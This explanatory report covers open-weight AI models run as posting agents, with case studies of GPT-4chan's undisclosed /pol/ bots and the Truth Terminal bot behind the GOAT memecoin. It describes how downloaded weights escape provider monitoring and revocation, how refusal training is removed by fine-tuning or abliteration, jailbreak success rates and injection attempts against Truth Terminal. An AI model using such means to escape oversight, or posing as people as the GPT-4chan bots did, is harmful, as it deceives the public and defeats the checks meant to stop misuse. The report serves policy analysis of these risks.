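# Open-weight AI models and agents told to spread content online

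## What changes when an AI model can be downloaded

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machine. Once the developer publishes the file that holds the trained model, users need neither an account nor a subscription. With software that reads and posts on the internet, such a model can work for days towards a goal that somebody typed once, such as "make this meme popular". Truth Terminal, a modified Llama model, spread a meme in 2024, and the same kind of system could promote a product or a political message. Who can stop such a system depends largely on where the model runs.

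### From one instruction to many posts

Suppose someone types that instruction, attaches a picture of a frog and leaves the computer on overnight. A language model on its own would reply with some suggestions and stop. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, so it takes many actions towards a goal without needing a new instruction for each. Agent software, such as OpenClaw, is the program around the model that provides the loop, a memory, a schedule and access to accounts. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it its goal.

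The software first fetches recent posts from a social network and passes them to the model along with the goal. The model returns a suggested next step in text, such as replying to a popular post about football. On the next pass it writes a caption for the frog, and the software publishes it. An hour later the software collects the likes and replies and passes them to the model with a note of what the agent has tried. The football reply did badly, so the model suggests posting about cats instead. This continues until the operator switches the agent off or something else stops it.

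No step in this is hard for a current model, even a small one. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) ran three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on a laptop. Each passed 13 or 14 of 14 checks on calling tools, which is how a model gets the software around it to do something. Only the smallest model was tested on whole agent loops, and it did less well, passing three of six, or five of six when it could write notes to itself before answering. An occasional failed loop matters very little to the operator of an agent that posts jokes.

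The operator needs a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone who has them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever its licence says about use. "Open source" usually means more than this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the recipe for the training data, but an operator doesn't need the recipe to run a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to the weights as the part that matters most for governance, because it lets others repurpose a model.

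A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, runs only on its provider's servers. Users reach it through an account or an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to the provider.

People who hold a model's weights can also change them. An operator might fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data, to give it a particular sense of humour. Fine-tuning takes somewhat more hardware than running the model. For Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a practical minimum of one data-centre card for a light fine-tune and eight for a full one. Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing open models, and its announcement included settings for connecting Muse Glimmer to OpenClaw. Meta promised that users could go "from download to working agent in minutes", according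 to Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*.

### Five points at which someone can stop it

An operator's instruction to spread content online can fail at five points. The model may refuse it. The model's provider may notice the activity, and may then cut off the user. The social network may act against the accounts that post the content, and the operator may face legal action.

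Developers train a model to decline certain requests, commonly by having people rate its answers. They then attack the model and retrain it on whatever got through. This method has limits even on hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, on which an attacker with ten tries could get round the safeguards about half the time. Because refusal training alters the weights, a fresh copy on a private machine will decline what the model declined on the developer's servers, but the operator can remove this training's effect by fine-tuning the copy.

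A downloaded model does not include the provider's monitoring, which runs separately from the model on the provider's own servers. There, the provider can check prompts, answers and even the computation in between, often with classifiers (programs that flag suspect text). When the model runs on a private machine, only the operator sees the prompts and decides whether to install any filters. Bengio and colleagues describe downloaded models as open to use and modification without the original developer's oversight or control.

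Revocation, or ending a user's access to a model, is the provider's bluntest tool and probably its most effective one against an agent. Each turn of the agent's loop sends a new request to the provider's servers, so an agent that loses access stops at the next turn. Revocation can also cut off every user at once. Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 over security concerns. A downloaded model sends no requests to its developer, so the developer cannot revoke access to it.

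A social network has the same options whether or not the operator has downloaded the model, because it sees only accounts and posts. It can suspend the accounts, limit how far their posts spread or ask for proof that a person is behind them. It can also look for fakes by how accounts act and connect, which is called behavioural detection. An operator who runs the model privately is still subject to these measures, because reaching readers means posting where they are, on somebody else's servers.

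Legal action is also still possible, because it targets the operator rather than the model. But it is harder when the operator runs the model on a private machine, because there is no provider with payment details and logs that an investigator can request. The licence on the weights is of little help. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited, as a sign that such terms are hard to enforce.

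Many users of open-weight models never download them and instead pay a hosting company to run them. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight. A hosting company can monitor its customers and close their accounts, much as the original developer could. But a banned customer can switch to any other company that may offer the same model, whereas a developer that keeps its weights private can shut a user out of the model altogether.

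### Why refusal does little here, even on hosted models

Refusal works best when the harm is clear from the request itself. A question about making a nerve agent gives a model most of what it needs to decline. But marketing staff and ordinary users make requests like "Write a funny caption for this frog" every working day, so the wording gives a model little reason to refuse. Spreading a meme is usually lawful, as is paying someone to spread it.

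Spreading content online can be harmful when forty accounts pose as unconnected people, when there are so many posts that they crowd out everyone else, or when the operator is hiding a client with a stake in an election. None of this is visible in a single request, because the forty-first caption looks just like the first.

Some operators will reveal the deception in their prompts, for example by telling the model to pose as a list of invented voters, and a well-trained model may decline. An agent's prompt can also give the model more evidence than a chat message would, such as the goal and a record of earlier posts. But a model trained to decline on weaker evidence would also decline ordinary advertising work, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Developers also cannot easily keep a model from learning to write catchy captions, which is a simple ability. They can remove dangerous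 material from the training data, but Bengio and colleagues report that this seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text.

The provider of a hosted model can detect the misuse of a model to spread content online more easily than the model can. It can see that one customer has asked for the same message in forty voices, every hour, for three weeks. That pattern is evidence of scale and often of deception, and the provider can respond by closing the account. Monitoring and revocation are therefore more important than refusal for this kind of misuse, and an operator who downloads the weights escapes both. The loss of refusal matters less here than it would for weapons, although it gets most of the attention in debates about open models.

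### How good the downloadable models are in late 2026

None of this would matter much if the models available for download were poor. They are a few months behind the best hosted ones.

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later it still led all open-weight models. Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba are also large Chinese publishers. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, leads among American open-weight models.

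*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The Ergo model, which scored 323, was 177 days behind. The leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

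Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, put the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, is close to Epoch AI's. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

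Public benchmarks probably also understate how far behind open models are. Raschka's method puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind when its weights came out. In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the same model was six months behind, because it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Three months is therefore best read as a lower bound, and about six is more likely in practice.

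Mozilla estimates that open and hosted models differ on tasks that take a human expert between eight and twelve hours, and that either kind can do shorter tasks. Either kind would therefore be enough for the frog, because one turn of the posting loop would take a person a few minutes. A campaign lasts much longer, but it consists of many short turns, and a bad post does not spoil the ones after it.

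### What runs on one machine

The strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that the files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for serving the model requires 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who hold it cannot run it. An operator of a model this size will generally have to rent the hardware or pay a hosting company, so a third party is again able to intervene.

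A consumer machine can hold a model of around 30 billion parameters if the model is compressed. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 30 billion weights fill about 60 gigabytes, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, in about four bits, with some loss of quality. According to The Daily Jagran's *Meta Launches Muse Glimmer AI Model For Local Agent Workflows*, this shrinks the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer from more than 55 gigabytes to less than 20, so it fits on a system with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory.

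A model that fits on a computer may still run poorly on it. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, about 17 gigabytes when compressed, on a range of machines. On a single top gaming card, one of the standard programs for running models left room for only about 32,000 tokens of text at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and wrote about 20 tokens a second. Another program was nearly three times as fast. Using the full 262,000 tokens that the model can handle required a second card, in a machine that would cost more than $13,000.

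Those limits hardly affect an agent that promotes a meme, though they would frustrate a programmer with a large body of code. A window of 32,000 tokens holds several hundred short posts, and a machine that writes 20 tokens a second can produce about 1.7 million tokens a day. An operator with one gaming card is more likely to run short of accounts that the platform has not yet suspended than of text.

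A model of this size is further behind the best hosted models than the headline lag suggests. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip 23 index points below the top model, compared with ten points for the best open model that fits on one server. That single chip may be a data-centre part with several times the memory of a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a model running on a gaming card could match the best models from six to twelve months earlier, but warned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks.

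### Why nobody can recall the copies

Model weights can be copied and moved like any other files. *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive* (Buntz, March 2026) describes putting a model of about 19 gigabytes on a portable drive and plugging it into a laptop. The model ran slowly, but within minutes the laptop had a working chat program that needed no cloud service, access key or subscription. Alibaba has no list of such drives and no way to disable them remotely.

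A developer that regrets releasing a model can remove the files from its own page, which stops new downloads from there. It can also publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can ignore it. Neither step affects existing copies, and each of those can be copied again. Özcan and colleagues write that there is "no undo button". Often the developer has also given up the legal means to stop further copying. Meta, for example, released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone who receives the files an irrevocable right to copy them and pass them on.

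Developers therefore have most of their influence before they publish a model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, reflects this. Özcan and colleagues report that its drafters acknowledged how difficult it is to monitor misuse once a model's weights are public, and encouraged developers to focus on safeguards before release and on telling later users about the risks.

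## GPT-4chan, 2022: a model taken down after release

In June 2022, Hugging Face tried to withdraw the model GPT-4chan within days of its publication. Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI research, had trained it to imitate an especially hateful 4chan message board. Before publishing the model, he let it post on that board more than 30,000 times without telling users that a machine was writing.

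### How Kilcher made the model and ran the bots

Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, on a public collection of posts from "Politically Incorrect" (/pol/), a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) had published the collection with their paper *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, hoping it would help researchers study hate speech and how ideas travel from 4chan to the rest of the web. 4chan deletes threads about a week after they drop off the board, so the team's program checked the list of active threads every five minutes and saved each thread once it had closed. The team gathered 134.5 million posts in more than 3.3 million threads between June 2016 and November 2019.

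Running a bot on /pol/ was easy because 4chan requires no account and the board has very little moderation. The Next Web reports that Kilcher ran one bot for 48 hours and added nine more for the second 24. This probably explains why Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports nine bots and Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports ten. On the second day, the bots posted about 15,000 times, or more than once a minute each.

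Kilcher said this was over a tenth of all posts on the board that day. The figure is his own, but it is consistent with other reports of the board's traffic. Papasavva and colleagues counted an average of about 112,000 posts a day, and The Next Web reported around 150,000 a day for 2022. Kilcher then improved the bots and ran them for another day, bringing the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

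The first bot's language blended in on /pol/, but users detected it, crudely, from its behaviour. Each post on the board shows the flag of the country it appears to come from, and users noticed posts with the Seychelles flag turning up all over the board. Many of the bot's replies were also blank. People on /pol/ post without text too, but they usually attach an image, which the bot could not do. Some users suspected a bot and others an undercover official. After two days many had concluded it was a bot, and Kilcher switched it off. By his account, most users never noticed the other nine bots.

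Kilcher probably could not have done the same with GPT-3, OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student in data science, told him in a tweet cited in *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) that OpenAI would have banned him for trying and that he had used GPT-J to get around this.

### Hugging Face's response

Kilcher uploaded the weights to Hugging Face and published a website where anyone could try the model, along with code for running it on a server. He did not release the code for the bots, which he described in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022) as the hard part of the engineering. The model's page warned that offensive output was very likely and advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits.

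He had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. The company was working on gating, which requires users to meet conditions before they can download a model, but the feature was not ready. A staff member later wrote in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on the model's page, that Hugging Face should have asked him to delay the release.

When researchers complained, Hugging Face at first left the weights up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave the reasons in another discussion, KCramer's *Decision to Post*. The company had required the page and the video to warn clearly about the model, and the widget for trying it in a browser to stay off. Delangue called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but saw value in letting researchers compare the model with others and study a kind of text that sometimes ends up in training data. Another commenter objected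 that the widget was the smaller danger because it produced one reply at a time, while anyone with the weights could generate thousands automatically, as Kilcher had.

On 7 June the company switched on a hurried first version of gating. Delangue tweeted that the technical team in Paris had worked on it as soon as they woke up (Fortune, 2022). Users had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

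Hugging Face soon blocked all downloads, and it later made the block indefinite. Kilcher had offered to accept any warning, registration or other condition. Staff replied that they could find no licence or gate that would ensure that people used the model only for research. Probably no gate could ensure that, since only the user sees what a downloaded model does.

The Gradient reports that the model was downloaded more than 1,400 times before the block. Its writer thought the users were clearly not academics, but the number of downloads can't be used to identify the users or count them.

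By then copies existed elsewhere. The Internet Archive's entry for one of them, *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022), is dated 7 June, the day gating began. Kilcher asked whether he could link to another source from the model's page, and a staff member thought not, since that would defeat the purpose of the block. The block also gave some people a reason to make more copies. In *Conditions for availability*, a commenter writing for Cynthia Systems, a Californian company, announced that the company would back up models that others might consider inappropriate or controversial.

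### The condemnation and Kilcher's reply

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model. Vee counts 360 signatories by 5 July, mostly from universities and technology companies. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* names the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among them. Liang accepted that there are good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but thought there were none for Kilcher's deployment.

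Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, argued that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent, on a site that many teenagers use, and that no ethics board would have allowed it. Oakden-Rayner added that publishing the weights made it easier for others to do the same, and wanted hubs to control access to such models the way medical researchers control access to sensitive patient data. Applicants for those datasets describe their research and sign an agreement, and some must pass a course in research ethics before they receive the files. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more worried about scale. He told Vice that if one person could post 30,000 comments in a few days, a coordinated group of a hundred could do far more harm.

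Kilcher answered that nobody had named a harm this model made possible that GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or a list of swear words did not. Readers of /pol/ expect bots and abuse, he said, and his bots were milder than most of what they see there. He had limited how long the bots ran and withheld their code. On most websites the login system would have stopped his way of posting, and even 4chan had blocked him. He also found the model hard to steer towards any particular target, so it would have been a poor tool for an organised hate campaign. As a research result, he reported that GPT-4chan scored better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. He took this as a sign that the test was flawed.

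The ingredients were public, so a competent programmer could have made a similar model, and getting the posts onto a website was a real obstacle. But the project took about three months, according to The Gradient, and publishing the weights let others use the model without training it. The lack of a documented victim is weak evidence that the model did no harm, because this kind of harm would be hard to trace to a single source. Anna Rogers, another researcher, compared it to passive smoking, where the damage builds up. The TruthfulQA result did not require the bots or a public release. Kilcher told The Verge that if he had to criticise anything, it would mostly be the decision to start the project.

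Vee doubts that an "AI community" can set rules for this. A few hundred researchers with formal positions had signed a letter addressed, in effect, to thousands or perhaps millions of hobbyists who work outside any institution and have no ethics board overseeing them. A hub's rules at least apply to everyone who uses it.

### What a model hub can do today

Gating is now an ordinary feature of Hugging Face, but how much it restricts access depends on how requests are approved. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of how well refusal training withstands removal, put five altered models behind a gate with automatic approval. Users must log in and share their contact details, so there is a record of who has the weights, but anyone with an account can get them. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a remake of GPT-4chan based on a newer Alibaba model, has a stricter gate. Its makers review each request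 and promise access only to researchers, institutions and safety teams they can verify, which is close to what Oakden-Rayner proposed. Gating a model does not prevent other people from training similar ones. *GPT4chan Series Release* announced two, both larger than the original, though their maker left /pol/ out of the training data.

Licences can forbid uses that access gates would not detect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences that allow any use are losing share of downloads to licences that list forbidden uses. Google's terms for Gemma 2, for example, forbid attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* withheld its altered versions of a Gemma 2 model because of these terms, but other people had already put altered versions of the same model on Hugging Face. Many uploaders state no terms. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites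 an analysis of 159,000 models on the site, only 32% of which had a stated licence.

A hub can also label a model or remove it. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan's weights but kept the discussions public and still lists the page on Kilcher's profile. It has been more lenient with models that users have altered to remove their safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on the site. Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of them, about one in six, as violating its content policy, with a notice on the model's page that it was not for all audiences.

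10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a later count. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through every repository (a page with its files) from 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 candidates, then had GPT-5 sort them by type and discard false matches. This left 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, of which 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were blends of several models or datasets.

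The larger figure therefore overstates the number of distinct models by a factor of about three. The search may also have missed models whose uploaders did not advertise the change. The two studies cover different periods and count differently, so their totals can't be compared to measure growth. But 10a Labs found in its own data that the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after the release in late 2025 of a tool that automated the alterations.

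### What removal still achieves

Removing one of these repositories usually leaves the model available. 10a Labs found that other users had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, and that three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest account had made 2,905 copies. The second largest, with 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Many copies are also on other hubs, which Hugging Face does not control.

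But people seem to use the models that are easiest to install. 10a Labs also counted new applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that were built on altered models. These rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in altered models and coincided with the growth of Ollama, which lets users install a model with a single command. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. This is only a correlation, and interest in all kinds of AI was growing at the time, but it suggests that a hub can reduce a model's use by removing the convenient copies, even if the files survive elsewhere.

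One user reported in KCramer's thread that the standard code for loading GPT-4chan had stopped working, and another soon replied with the location of a copy. Anyone who arrived later had to know that copies existed, find one and trust that a stranger had not tampered with it. Obstacles like these deter people who are merely curious, but they matter much less to an operator who plans to run an agent for months, because that operator has to find the files only once. Someone promoting a product or a frog meme does not need a model that a hub would remove.

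## Truth Terminal, 2024: a modified Llama model that spread a meme

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X. In October 2024 it endorsed a cryptocurrency token named after a crude joke it had been repeating for months, and about a month later the token was worth more than a billion dollars on paper. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, made the bot by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models. Unlike GPT-4chan's bots, which had posed as people, Truth Terminal posted openly as an AI, and Ayrey helped choose what it published.

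### Two chatbots and a joke religion

In early 2024 Ayrey started holding long conversations with Claude Opus, a hosted model from Anthropic. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, reports that he avoided requests the model was sure to refuse, such as drug recipes, and gradually led it into stranger talk about sex, consciousness and disappearing into the void. To free up his evenings, he then set two copies of Claude talking to each other automatically. He had prompted one at length about self-awareness. He gave the other a prompt, then popular among hobbyists, that made it simulate a computer instead of acting as a helpful assistant.

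Ayrey put the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms, which grew to about 9,000 conversations. In one, the models produced a mock scripture about Goatse, an obscene image from 1999 that pranksters tricked each other into opening. Ayrey thought the idea was "quite a sticky meme". He expanded on this "Goatse Gospel" in a paper that listed Claude Opus as his co-author, according to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024).

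The two AI models wrote the text, but Ayrey had written or chosen their prompts and picked this conversation out of thousands. Walker (2025) adds in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, a BBC article, that Ayrey's goading helped produce it. People often leave out his role and retell this as two AIs inventing a religion by themselves.

### Training the bot

Ayrey then wanted a model that could imitate him and keep talking to Claude in his place. He had used his conversations with Claude as a kind of diary, and he fine-tuned a Llama model on the transcripts. By his account, a mistake in his code meant that most of the training data came from moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse. As a result, the model learned to write like Ayrey at his most provocative. It also wrote a great deal about Goatse.

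The training data was small, though accounts of its size differ enormously. Ayrey put it at "maybe 500 megabytes" in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an Argentine retelling from 2026, mentions more than 500 pages, which would be only one or two megabytes of plain text. Either amount is tiny compared with the text Meta used to train Llama.

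It is unclear which Llama model Ayrey started from. Lazar and Agnew both say only "Llama 70b". Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a profile on a site about the Solana blockchain, names Llama 3.1. But the bot's first post on X is dated 17 June 2024, and Meta did not release Llama 3.1 until 23 July, as Willison (2024) recorded in *Introducing Llama 3.1*. An earlier model must have written the first five weeks of posts, probably Llama 3, which also came in a 70-billion-parameter size. Ayrey may have switched the bot to Llama 3.1 before the token appeared in October, or later writers may have assumed he used the newest version. Which model he used makes little difference to who could control the bot, because Meta had published the weights of both.

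Even when compressed, a model of that size is slightly too large to fit on a top gaming graphics card, so Ayrey may have rented hardware. MDZ describes the bot as running on Amazon's cloud servers but gives no further detail.

### The account and the $50,000

Ayrey connected the model to X through a program he calls World Interface. He says it lets the bot use a computer to open applications, browse the web and message other AI systems. The bot reads its feed on X and drafts posts and replies, often dozens a day. Many of the early ones were about forests, the future of AI, its relationship with Ayrey and a coming "Goatse singularity".

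Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and now runs a large investment firm, was among the bot's first few dozen followers. In July the bot told him in a public thread that it needed money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey. Ayrey says Andreessen asked him privately whether the bot was truly autonomous, and was satisfied with what he learned. On 9 July Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, which he later called a grant with no strings attached.

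According to MDZ, when Andreessen asked for a Bitcoin address for the payment, the bot made one up, and any money sent there would have been lost. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post.

In *Truth Terminal*, a summary of their podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) called the bot autonomous and said it generated its posts independently. But the day after the grant, Walker (2024) had already reported in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* that Ayrey acknowledged prompting the model and then posting what it wrote.

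### The GOAT token

In October the bot posted about a new species of Goatse called *Goatseus Maximus*, adding that it would keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence". On 10 October an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of its posts with a link to a new token of that name, GOAT for short. The token was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, whose price depends almost entirely on how many people are excited about it. The token's creator had launched it on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin.

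Ayrey says neither he nor the bot created GOAT. Lazar accepts that a person made it and says nobody knows who, but adds that Ayrey had signalled that he intended to do something similar in August.

People who launch or buy memecoins often send some to the celebrity the coin is about, hoping for a public endorsement that raises the price. Ayrey says this happened with GOAT. He asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin. Nearly all the answers were in favour, so he approved a post endorsing it.

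Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put the memecoin's market value at just under $300 million the week after the endorsement. Lazar reported that it had reached almost $900 million by 25 October. It passed $1 billion in November, and Pirate Wires gives a peak of $1.3 billion. A year later it was about $80 million, roughly 94% below that peak.

These figures multiply the latest price by the number of coins in existence. They do not measure how much money people put in, and the holders could not all have sold at that price. Lazar counted about 1.93 million coins in the bot's wallet, worth about $1 million on paper when the price reached 52 cents. The bot held about 0.2% of the roughly one billion coins. Ayrey reported holding another 1.25 million himself, then worth over $800,000.

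### How the approval step worked

In October 2025 Ayrey told Walker that Truth Terminal cannot post without his input. A language model picks each word partly at random, so Ayrey can run the same prompt several times to get different possible posts, which he calls branches, and select one. If the model is about to produce something truly horrible, such as a call to riot, he prompts it for more options. Otherwise he tries to choose the post that best represents what the model "intends", saying, "I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet."

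This arrangement blocks bad posts and also shapes the bot's apparent personality. If someone publishes the best of ten drafts, the account will be funnier and more consistent than the model alone. Readers don't see the rejected drafts, so they can't tell how much of the personality comes from the selection.

Ayrey's control may have been looser in 2024. Lazar wrote that October that the bot could post whatever it liked, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. A filter like that lets a post go out unless someone objects, whereas under the arrangement Ayrey described a year later, nothing goes out until he acts. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once promoted a token after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Either Ayrey let that post through or he was not checking every post. He later added a filter that reduced the bot's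 dealings with cryptocurrency accounts.

The approval step also limits how much the bot can post. If Ayrey spent half a minute reviewing each post, 50 posts a day would take him 25 minutes. At that pace, the 15,000 posts that the GPT-4chan bots published in one day would have taken 125 hours to review. An operator who wants to flood a platform therefore has a practical reason to skip approval, even if the content is harmless.

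The software around the model passed its text to Ayrey before publishing it. Llama's weights didn't require this step, and he could have removed it by changing his own code. He told Walker that full autonomy would be easy to set up but "irresponsible". Many operators have since let their agents post without approving each message, including those who connected OpenClaw agents to Moltbook in 2026.

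Requiring Ayrey's approval protected the bot's money better than it protected the market. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its coins by writing posts that contained instructions for the model. Lazar points out that this was futile because the bot could act only through Ayrey. But Ayrey approved the bot's endorsement of GOAT, and he came to own a large amount of the coin. He may well have been sincere about following the model's answers, but asking it repeatedly was a poor check because a model trained on jokes about Goatse was likely to respond favorably to a coin named after them. A reviewer with no stake in the price might have asked whether the post would lead strangers to lose money.

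### What carried the meme

The model supplied material for the meme by writing about Goatse for months, which few people would do, and by inventing the name that the coin's creator used. It could also reply to followers at length, which kept the joke growing. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) calls the episode a vivid illustration of hyperstition, the idea that a fiction can make itself real by spreading. The bot wrote that it would bring *Goatseus Maximus* into existence, and a reader created a coin with that name.

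The account had been writing about Goatse since at least early July, but by the autumn it had only what Lazar calls modest notoriety. Lazar, who had followed it from the start, was beginning to find it dull. The GOAT coin changed this within days, setting off the surge in October. A coin launched shortly before GOAT in honour of Fi, another AI account on X, failed to take off, so an association with an AI was evidently not enough to make a coin succeed.

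Andreessen's grant is one plausible reason for the difference, because it gave the bot a famous patron and a story journalists could tell in a sentence. But the grant came three months before the coin, so it can't explain the timing by itself. Andreessen also had no direct part in the trading that followed, according to a statement reported by Solana Compass, in which he said he did not own any GOAT.

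The meme probably spread most strongly because traders hoped to make money from it. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) explains how pump.fun sets prices. A formula raises a coin's price as people buy more of it, so each new buyer gets fewer coins for the same payment. Early buyers gain if others follow, so they have a reason to promote the meme every day until they sell, while someone who only finds it funny may share it once. Each trade also puts the coin's name back on the site's front page.

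Some of this promotion was automated too. Lazar describes swarms of simple bots on X that look for popular memes, draw attention to them and advertise coins based on them. People had set up these bots to make money, and the bots helped bring GOAT to traders.

Journalists and commentators then spread the story further. The Daily Dot traced much of the attention to a post by the account AISafetyMemes, which told followers that two AIs had created a meme and that another AI had become obsessed with it and spread it like a virus. By then the coin was worth about $150 million, and people were also sharing the claim that an AI was doing all this.

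### Did an AI spread a meme, or did people?

Ayrey gives some support to the view that the AI spread the meme. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through its humour, to act on its behalf. He also said he was unsure whether "the agent" was the model, the bot or the ideas themselves, which had moved people to make coins and promote them. On this view, the model's influence is no less real because a human helped.

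This comparison understates Ayrey's role. He chose the training material, connected the model to X, selected posts and repaired the wallet. A stranger made the coin, and traders raised its price in the hope of profit. The model may have been necessary for the joke to exist, but without these people it would have produced only a long series of odd posts.

One incident suggests that traders valued the idea of an AI author more than its writing. Lazar recounts that GOAT's price plummeted after someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. The posts had not changed. Fabian Stelzer, an AI researcher who spoke to Walker, compared the public to "an audience wanting to suspend their disbelief". People enjoyed treating the bot as an independent character, and many also had a financial stake in it.

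The better reading is that people spread the meme around a performance that a model mostly wrote. That is a weaker claim than the headlines made, but it is not especially reassuring, because an operator who wants to promote something does not need an agent that can persuade the public unaided. It may be enough to give an audience something entertaining and a reason to share it. Kevin Munger, a political scientist quoted by Walker, did not accuse Ayrey of anything illegal, but expected others to use such tools soon "to convince people to send their owners money".

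The case also can't show how often this would work. Traders made thousands of coins in the bot's honour, and only a few became famous. The largest, Fartcoin, reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), a paper about a similar agent called Zerebro, nevertheless cites GOAT as evidence that stories generated by AI can have tangible economic effects. It describes connecting Zerebro to the Truth Terminal project and using the Infinite Backrooms as a theme for the agent's posts.

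### From the hack to 2026

On 29 October 2024 hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to advertise a coin of their own. Ayrey says they had sent forged documents to the company that managed his website's domain. He regained the account after three days. Some people suspected that he had staged the theft, but an independent investigator published a report that supported his story. Truth Terminal's account and wallets were unaffected.

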